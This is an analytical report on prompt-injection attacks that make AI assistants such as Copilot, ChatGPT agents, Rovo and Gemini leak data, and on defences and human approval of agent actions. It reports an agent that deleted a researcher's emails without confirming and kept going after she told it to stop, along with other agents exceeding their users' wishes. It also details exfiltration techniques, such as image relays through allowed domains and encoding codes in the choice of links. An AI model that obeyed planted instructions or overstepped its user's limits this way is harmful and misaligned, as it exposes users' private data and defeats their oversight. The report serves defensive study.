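Copilot's software removed links to outside websites before displaying a reply, but it recognised only the usual Markdown form, which puts the address directly after the link text. It missed the reference form, which puts a label there and gives the address on a separate line. The renderer supported both forms, so reference links still worked, though the user had to click them. Markdown images have the same two forms, and the browser requests an image without a click.

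The browser then enforced the page's content security policy, which allowed images only from listed domains, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one on SharePoint, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation. A Teams preview service required no action from the user. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

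Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on June 11. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The details of the fix are less clear. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public information, write that Microsoft began stripping reference links and embedded images from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts.

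*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores reflect that the attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. The term "zero-click" slightly overstates this, because the victim still had to ask Copilot something. Ravia argues that EchoLeak was new because in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious page or file, or the attacker could take only a narrow range of data.

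### Which defence would have stopped it?

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with the steps of the attack. They expect the leak to fail against a strict list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that fetches only signed image addresses, or a person who reviews outside content. They expect it to succeed if the developer only tags outside text in the prompt or monitors outgoing traffic for sensitive data.

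Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so these are predictions, and one contradicts their own text. The comparison lists a default of answering only from internal sources as failing to stop the leak, but elsewhere they say EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used outside emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is right, because the planted instructions would not reach the model. However, Copilot also could not use a supplier's latest email to answer an employee's question about a project. Reddy and Gujral suggest including outside messages only when the user explicitly asks, which is a sensible default, but those requests would still be vulnerable.

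Ravia recommends detectors that run while the assistant is working. Aim Security sold such detectors, so it had a commercial reason to recommend them, and Microsoft's classifier had just failed at a similar task. Willison dislikes these products because even a detector that catches 95% of attacks leaves a determined attacker many chances to succeed.

### Other products, other ways out

The same combination appeared in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an agent that browses the web to write long reports. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored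 its own computers and browsers might not have detected the leak.

In January 2026 Willison described a leak in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including legal and medical messages, to a Google Form where the attacker could read them. This worked because Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form saves data that arrives in its web address. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

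In February 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated that AI agents in messaging apps could leak data through automatic link previews. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio agents among the products at risk.

### Two routes through Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its document store, Confluence. It can also connect to services such as Slack and Google Workspace. In August 2026, two security companies described different ways to steal data through Rovo.

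PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that begins with instructions in a file. Rovo collected Jira tickets and Confluence documents and sent them out through its tool for retrieving web addresses, without asking for approval. The attack worked even if the organisation had switched off web search, because the retrieval tool could still contact websites. An administrator might reasonably have assumed that the switch prevented this.

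Varonis' *RovoBlast* describes an attack that put a prompt for Atlassian's Rovo assistant in a link to Rovo. When a logged-in user clicked the link, the prompt appeared directly in Rovo Chat with no warning. The assistant's browsing agent then sent data to the public web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. The link led to Atlassian's real website, so the usual advice to check the domain before clicking would not have helped.

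Atlassian closed the link route on July 8, 2026. For the file route, The Hacker News (2026) identifies no patch and says that customers can only limit which apps and groups may use Rovo. This reduces the private data within reach but also takes Rovo away from people who use it.

Microsoft's Copilot had similar link flaws. Varonis reported one, Reprompt, in the personal version in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis then found another, SearchLeak, in the business version. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that one click on a link could give an attacker security codes, email messages, meeting details and files. The Next Web notes that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 because the scoring system deducts for the click. The score is a poor guide to the harm, since a stolen security code is equally useful whether or not the theft required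 a click. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw.

### ReLeak in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, TechRadar reported on another set of Copilot flaws, called ReLeak. Researchers at Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025, built attacks on these flaws to test Copilot and disclosed them in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Cato knew of no affected customers, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026). The headline of TechRadar's story, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), makes the tests sound like real attacks by describing a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

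Like EchoLeak, all the attacks began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions failed again. Copilot then used the victim's permissions to find confidential information, which could leak in three ways.

One leak used an image. The browser's policy restricted where images could come from, but Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image and passed the data to the attacker's server. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the Teams route had left at least one other service on the list that could relay a request.

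Copilot could also save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in its address. The user didn't have to open the file. The researchers saw a request arrive from outside the user's computer between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. Tamilselvan reports that the request's timing and headers were consistent with automated link inspection. If so, the data was sent when software probably run by Microsoft to protect people from dangerous links checked the address.

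Finally, Copilot could run a program that sent the data directly. Microsoft says Copilot's code interpreter runs in isolated virtual machines that block incoming and outgoing traffic, but Cato saw a program running there contact an outside server. The isolation relied on connection settings that a program could change, and only a block in the surrounding network would have been reliable.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates of the fixes, which Microsoft made on its own servers. Microsoft took at most 50 days to fix the code flaw, which it rated critical with a score of 8.6, and at least 87 days to fix the image flaw.

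| Case | Planted text | Data in reach | Way out | Click needed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Mail, files, chats | Image relayed by Teams | No | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Gmail inbox | Address visited by the agent | No | 2025 |
| Superhuman | Email | Other emails | Image address saved by Google Forms | No | Yes |
| Rovo, file route | File | Jira and Confluence | Web retrieval tool | No | No fix reported in August 2026 |
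| Rovo, link route | Link | Whatever Rovo could read | Browsing agent | Yes | July 8, 2026 |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Whatever the user could read | Image fetched by Bing | No | November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak, file | Email | Whatever the user could read | Background check of a saved file | No | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Whatever the user could read | Program in the code interpreter | No | September 17, 2026 |

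Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. The company sells AI security, but the table supports its conclusion on one point, since an email from a stranger could still direct Copilot to private data. The channels for leaking data had changed, partly because Copilot could now do more, and a browser policy has no effect on a document scanner or a code interpreter.

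It is encouraging that no victims are known, but outsiders can't easily check whether there were any. In several of these cases, the provider's servers sent the request, so a customer would have to rely on the provider's logs.

### Fetching only known addresses

Data can leak through a web address only if the model can choose or alter the address. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted that choice.

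In January 2026 OpenAI described a check that ChatGPT's software makes before an agent automatically loads a page or image. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, keeps an index of addresses it has seen on the public web. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may load it. An address the model has just constructed from a user's private email will almost certainly not be there. Because the check covers the whole address, it also guards against requests relayed through trusted domains, which had bypassed the lists used by Microsoft and Superhuman.

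According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's web fetch tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message, a search result or the output of another tool. Claude therefore can't leak a password by adding it to the end of an address and fetching the result. Anthropic recommends switching the tool off, or restricting it to trusted domains, when Claude handles untrusted text together with sensitive data, and acknowledges that some risk remains.

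Neither rule fully prevents leaks, because the choice among permitted addresses also carries information. Suppose a planted email contains ten links to the attacker's website, one for each digit. All ten are in the conversation, so Claude is allowed to fetch them. If it fetches the links that match a six-digit login code in order, the attacker's server receives the code, even though no address contains private data.

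Anthropic lets developers limit the number of fetches. A limit of five would stop this version of the attack, but the attacker could plant 100 links, one for each pair of digits, and need only three fetches. The attack is more practical for short login codes than for long documents, which would make it slow and conspicuous.

The same trick can get past a public index if the attacker publishes the pages early enough for the crawler to find them. Radware, the security company that found ShadowLeak, demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT, which it published in January 2026 as ZombieAgent. OpenAI had stopped the agent from altering addresses, so Radware supplied a ready-made address for each character. OpenAI fixed the flaw before publication. Returning a stored copy of the page would prevent such leaks more reliably, because the attacker's server would receive no request.

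These checks apply to the address and don't make the page trustworthy, as OpenAI acknowledges in describing its own checks. A public page can contain false information or a new prompt injection, and the agent will read it.

### Removing links and warning users

If ChatGPT's software doesn't find an address in the index, it can have the agent try another website or warn the user before opening the link. The warning lets people notice a strange address, but it is less useful if the data in it looks like the long strings of letters in many legitimate links.

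Many useful links, such as shared document invitations and password reset links, are also absent from any public index because each has to be unique to its recipient. Users will therefore see warnings about links they want, and may learn to click through the warnings.

In June 2025 Google explained that the Gemini assistant doesn't display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's image attack doesn't work on it. Gemini also removes links that Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, marks as suspicious. Safe Browsing may not yet recognise an attacker's new website as dangerous, and attackers can also use legitimate addresses, as when Superhuman leaked data to a Google address. Blocking all outside images is the stronger protection because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, but it also blocks harmless images that users ask for, such as pictures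 of holiday cottages.

Microsoft said in July 2025 that it used fixed rules to block known ways of leaking data through Markdown images and untrusted links. A fixed rule works whatever the model writes, provided it covers the route by which the data leaves. EchoLeak's reference links suggest that developers could improve such rules by letting the renderer identify the links and images in a reply first, then checking every address it finds. The check would then cover everything the renderer treats as a link or image. Stopping ReLeak's image attack would still have required a further check on Bing's own requests.

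### Modes that cut outside connections

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations and people at particular risk of attack. It disables or restricts some ChatGPT features so that they can't send data out. Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT doesn't show images in its replies, and features such as Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable.

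This protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the planted instructions. However, a stored page can still contain an injection that makes ChatGPT give a false answer. Data could also leak through connected apps. Administrators choose which apps and app actions remain available. If they allow an app to post comments in a workspace that outsiders can read, an attacker may be able to extract data without a web request.

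Losing live browsing matters most for questions about prices, timetables or recent news, since a stored copy may be out of date. A law firm that mainly asks about its own files might hardly notice. A journalist at risk of surveillance, who needs both security and current information, would have to use two assistants or switch the mode on and off.

Such a mode can fail the way Rovo's web search switch did. A setting meant to block all outside connections has to cover every component that can make one, including background services that act after the conversation. It is safest to enforce the setting at the network level, because that also blocks connections from any tool the developers overlooked.

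### Sandboxes for generated pages and programs

Some assistants write small web pages, such as a calculator or an interactive chart, and run them beside the chat. These pages need scripts, so the developer can't escape the whole output as text. A browser can instead run the page in a *sandbox*, a frame isolated from the rest of the site. A script in the frame can't read the surrounding conversation or use the visitor's login. A content security policy on the frame can also stop the script from contacting other websites.

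Anthropic displays pages that Claude writes, called artifacts, in this kind of frame on a separate domain. This protects the rest of the site from malicious scripts, but the model may already have put private data into the page. If the page contains an ordinary link with that data in its address, a user who clicks the link sends the data out. The page could also display a convincing but false message. Allowing the page to load outside libraries makes it more useful but requires another list of trusted domains.

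Programs that run on the provider's servers have the same problem. In October 2025 Rehberger, who had found many of the earlier image leaks, demonstrated a leak from the environment where Claude runs code. Its default settings allowed connections to a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API, where anyone could open an account, just as anyone could create a Google form. Planted instructions could make Claude upload the user's data there with the attacker's API key, and the attacker could then collect it from their own account.

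Administrators can completely block network access for the code Claude runs. Programs that only analyse an uploaded spreadsheet will often still work, but they can't download extra software. The program must not be able to change the restriction, as Copilot's code interpreter showed.

### Choosing from approved components

A2UI, an open-source format that Google published in December 2025, avoids running generated pages. If a user wants to book a restaurant table, for example, the agent sends a structured description of a form with a date picker, a field for the number of guests and a button. The app draws each part with its own code, choosing from a catalogue of components that its developers have approved. Because the description is data, a planted instruction can't make the agent insert a script into it, and the app can refuse to draw anything that isn't in the catalogue.

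This applies the idea behind Smart Reply to the interface. Developers approve the parts in advance, and the model arranges them. Unlike Smart Reply's sentences, the parts have blanks for the model to fill in, so even a button's label can contain a sentence written by an attacker.

An attacker who influences the agent could use approved components to ask for a password. The form might look more convincing than a generated page, because the app would draw it in the company's usual style. A developer can reduce this risk by offering no general text field or by locking the labels on sensitive forms.

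A2UI's standard components also include an image loaded from a web address. An app that loads any address the agent supplies can leak data the way ChatGPT did in 2023. The developer can replace that component with one that accepts only the ID number of a picture the app has already stored. This is little trouble for a restaurant's own photographs, but an assistant that compares restaurants across the web would need pictures nobody has stored in advance, so its developers would have to decide which addresses it may load.

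## Human review of output and actions, 2025–2026

Restricting links, images and page components limits what a reply can make a browser do, but users still have to decide whether to believe the text and rely on it. Products also ask people to decide whether the software may carry out an action, at a point called a *confirmation step*. In both cases, people can catch only the problems that the product makes visible.

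### A false security warning in Gmail

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how an email can plant a false warning in the summary that Google's Gemini writes of it. A researcher submitted the demonstration to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for AI security flaws. The sender hid an instruction in the email in white, zero-size text. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call.

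The email contained no link or attachment for a spam filter to catch. The warning appeared in Google's interface, so it looked like a message from Google. The attacker didn't need Gemini to send any data, because a worried user might read out the password over the phone. Google had switched on summaries of email threads by default for its business customers, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*.

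Google said it was adding safeguards and had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack (Knutsson, *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks*, 2025). A Google help page says that Gemini may now warn the user, leave out the malicious content or decline to summarise. All three responses require Gemini to recognise the attack.

Figueroa suggested removing invisible text before the model reads the email, which works whatever the text says. He also suggested checking summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language. That check would catch this warning, but it would also flag an accurate summary of a plumber's email if the summary included his phone number.

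### Characters that the screen doesn't show

Some characters are invisible whatever their colour or size. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a block of 128 "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Screens normally don't display them, but many language models can read them. Their main legitimate use is in a few emoji, such as the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. A developer can delete the tag characters before text reaches the model, but this turns those flags into plain black ones.

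In 2025 the security company FireTail tested several assistants with invisible characters. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reported that Google declined to fix the problem and classed the attack as social engineering, which made it the user's responsibility. Such an attack does often end with a person being fooled, but users can't check text that their screen doesn't show, and Google can delete it.

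A model can also write invisible characters in its answers. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* points out that a person who forwards, copies or approves such text may pass on data or instructions without seeing them. Developers should therefore remove these characters from the model's output as well as its input, or display each one as a visible symbol.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

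Microsoft (2026) found companies using assistants' memory features to promote themselves. Their web pages had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including some in health and financial services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools let any website add such a button.

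Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' recommendations, so its findings show that companies want to influence assistants this way, but not how many users have received biased advice. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

A successful attempt would be harder to notice than the false password warning. A user might click the button in March and ask for advice on accounting software in May. Nothing in the May conversation would look odd, and the answer could cite only genuine sources. Microsoft advises users to inspect their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. Inspecting the memories is the better check, because the planted note could also influence the explanation. A product could make that check easier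 by showing which memories it had used for an answer.

### How many people notice

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their assistant. Each of 303 participants did three realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate when one CV contained a hidden note to the model. The researchers didn't tell participants the study was about security. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

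| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after a suspicious reply | 25.0% |

Only 24% of participants noticed the message shown at the start, and 2.7% correctly identified an attack across the study. Before the tasks, about three quarters had said they often check an AI's output, but one explained that he looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the logic.

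The interrupting alert did best, but it appeared when the output really was suspicious, an advantage that real products may lack. Its five-point lead over the reminder is also unreliable. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, and the lead could easily be chance if the two groups being compared had 60 people each.

Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants, at 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice at the start. Li and colleagues think experts concentrate on the quality of the result and trust the process. The difference was small, so the safer conclusion is that expertise didn't help much.

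### Reading with the source, and listening without it

OpenAI advises developers to give anyone reviewing a summary of notes easy access to the original notes. How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the summary.

If an assistant reduces a 1,200-word email thread to 60 words, a person reading four words a second needs 15 seconds for the summary and five minutes for the thread. A reader who doubts one sentence can check it against the thread. This would expose the false password warning, because the visible email contains nothing about a password. It would also expose a changed payment date, but only if the reader thought to check the date. To find out whether the summary left something out, the reader has to go through the whole thread, so the summary saves no time.

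A product can make a summary easier to check by linking each sentence to the passage that supports it, so that unsupported sentences stand out. The software would have to look for support only in text the user can see. Otherwise, it might link a false warning to the hidden instruction that produced it. The links would not show what the summary leaves out.

Voice assistants describe content without showing users the source. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, gives the example of a calendar invitation whose title looks normal on screen but contains hidden text that Gemini reads. A user at a desk can open the invitation and see that it doesn't match what Gemini said, but someone listening while driving hears only the attacker's version.

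Approving actions by voice has similar problems. Two spellings of a name can sound identical, and a listener can't glance back at an amount or compare two long lists. A voice product could read out the recipient and the amount for a simple payment, but postpone approval of a contract or an email with attachments until the user is at a screen.

### Four things to approve

A confirmation step can ask about a draft, a single action, the exact changes an action will make, or a whole plan.

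| What the person approves | What they can judge | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A draft | Wording and recipient | Hidden characters, plausible false facts |
| A short description of one action | Whether the action seems reasonable | Its details and its history |
| A preview of exact changes | Recipient, amount, files affected | Where the contents came from |
| A whole plan | Purpose and order of the steps | Values found later, departures from the plan |

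Drafts suit text that a person would otherwise have written, and reviewing them can slow the spread of an email that copies itself, even if users are careless. Previews are more useful for payments and file edits, where one wrong detail matters. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of many, but the plan limits the agent only if software enforces it, as in the plan-then-execute pattern.

People appear to examine plans more critically than single actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those users presumably rejected plans because they disliked the approach, not because they saw a danger. Engineers using HULA, another coding system, approved 82% of its plans, according to *Waypoint* (2026). *Waypoint* also found that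 people sometimes put less effort into reviewing code, assuming that the agent had followed the plan.

The software itself must enforce the confirmation step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the model's prompt, so nothing outside the model prevented the deletions.

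### What an approver needs to see

A preview can describe an action accurately without showing the reviewer what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't tell from the request that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

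The researchers showed each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and asked the volunteer to judge 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
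| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were clearly less common among people who saw more information. It is less certain that stating the consequence worked better than showing the full log. After adjustment, the difference could have been anywhere from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people using either interface approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

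Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Even with the best interface, they let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. An ordinary user may see hundreds of harmless requests before an unsafe one.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind that interface, which records where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations without a human reviewer. When it could block actions, the share of attacks with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. If software can trace a file back to the raw invoices, it makes sense to let it block the email as well as inform the approver.

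The history of a file is one of several things that an ordinary prompt leaves out.

| Problem | Can the reviewer detect it? |
|---|---|
| Email addressed to the wrong person | Yes, if the prompt shows the full address |
| Attachment made from forbidden data | Only with the file's history |
| Script that does more than its name suggests | Only by reading the script |
| One altered fact in a summary | Only by checking the source |
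| Invisible characters | Not unless the software reveals them |

Showing users every step an agent takes does not ensure that they will notice its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read an agent's step-by-step record. The researchers then designed an interface to help people find errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that this interface improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

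### Approval rates and fatigue

When Anthropic introduced automatic approval, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably harmless.

Other evidence does suggest approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to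 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that asking users less often is a remedy. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

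| Design | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model correctly referred all seven excessive actions to users, who then approved nearly half of them. The users who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. This group performed worst but felt as much in control as the others.

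"Excessive" here doesn't always mean harmful. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Letting the agent read private messages is harder to justify, because it had no need to read them. About 35% of those who had to approve each action allowed it, compared with 74% of the rule-writers who received a prompt about it. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random.

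### Why Anthropic made automatic approval the default

Anthropic released *auto mode* for Claude Code as a research preview on March 24, 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit those in the user's project without further checks. A classifier, itself a Claude model, reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly.

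The classifier first makes a quick decision and reasons at length only about actions it has flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user.

Of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the longer check reduced this to 0.4%. The longer check also cleared some actions that the quick check had rightly stopped. The two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond the user's wishes, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone, and Anthropic accepted this higher miss rate in return for far fewer interruptions.

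Anthropic defends the new default mainly by comparing auto mode with people. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

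Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so adding human reviewers like these to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

### Objections to automatic approval

The testers were not protecting their own work. An engineer whose mistake could delete a company's database has more reason to read the prompt, so the 13.6% figure may be far too low for such engineers. Anthropic partly concedes this. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working systems. But it says few people review that carefully in practice.

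Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, as graded by a model, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) raises a more general concern that a system may produce the validation used to justify its own actions. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but both are Claude models and could misinterpret a user in the same way. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit the agent to erase the work's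 history.

Testers have got dangerous actions past both human approvers and automatic approval. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automatic approval classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs tried 720 planted attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

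Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells the models that can now work for hours without interruption. But it has published the classifier's failures as well as its successes, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to be meaningful even with considerable doubt about the testers. The evidence supports using auto mode to replace approving actions out of habit, but not to replace careful human review of the few actions that could do lasting damage.

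### Reviewing outputs at the pace of an agent

OpenAI advises having people review outputs and considers this especially important for generated code. Agents also now produce more actions to review in coding than in any other area.

If an agent asks for approval 200 times in a day, reviewing the requests would take about an hour and 50 minutes at 33.2 seconds each, the time people took per decision with the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study. Short descriptions would reduce this to 54 minutes, but with them people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The study's participants made only 12 decisions each, while Anthropic's testers had become much less careful by their fiftieth decision.

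The advice works well for a doctor who checks three letters or a manager who approves one payment. For an agent, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the review to the possible damage. Routine browsing may need only a log and a later check, but sending money, deleting data or writing to outsiders should generally require a preview or explicit approval. At the classifier's false alarm rate of 0.4%, 200 ordinary actions a day would produce less than one mistaken block on average, which leaves the user time to examine the important requests.

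Making actions reversible reduces the number of decisions that people have to get right in advance. If software moves deleted files to a recycle bin and saves edits as new versions, users can undo mistakes later. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Neither helps once an email has reached the wrong person, so emails still need to be checked before they are sent.

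Experienced users already seem to be moving towards this kind of supervision. Anthropic's measurements, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, indicate that these users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. To know when to interrupt, they need an accurate account of what the agent is doing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that an agent's summary can hide the decisive step, so the account should come from the software that carries out the actions.
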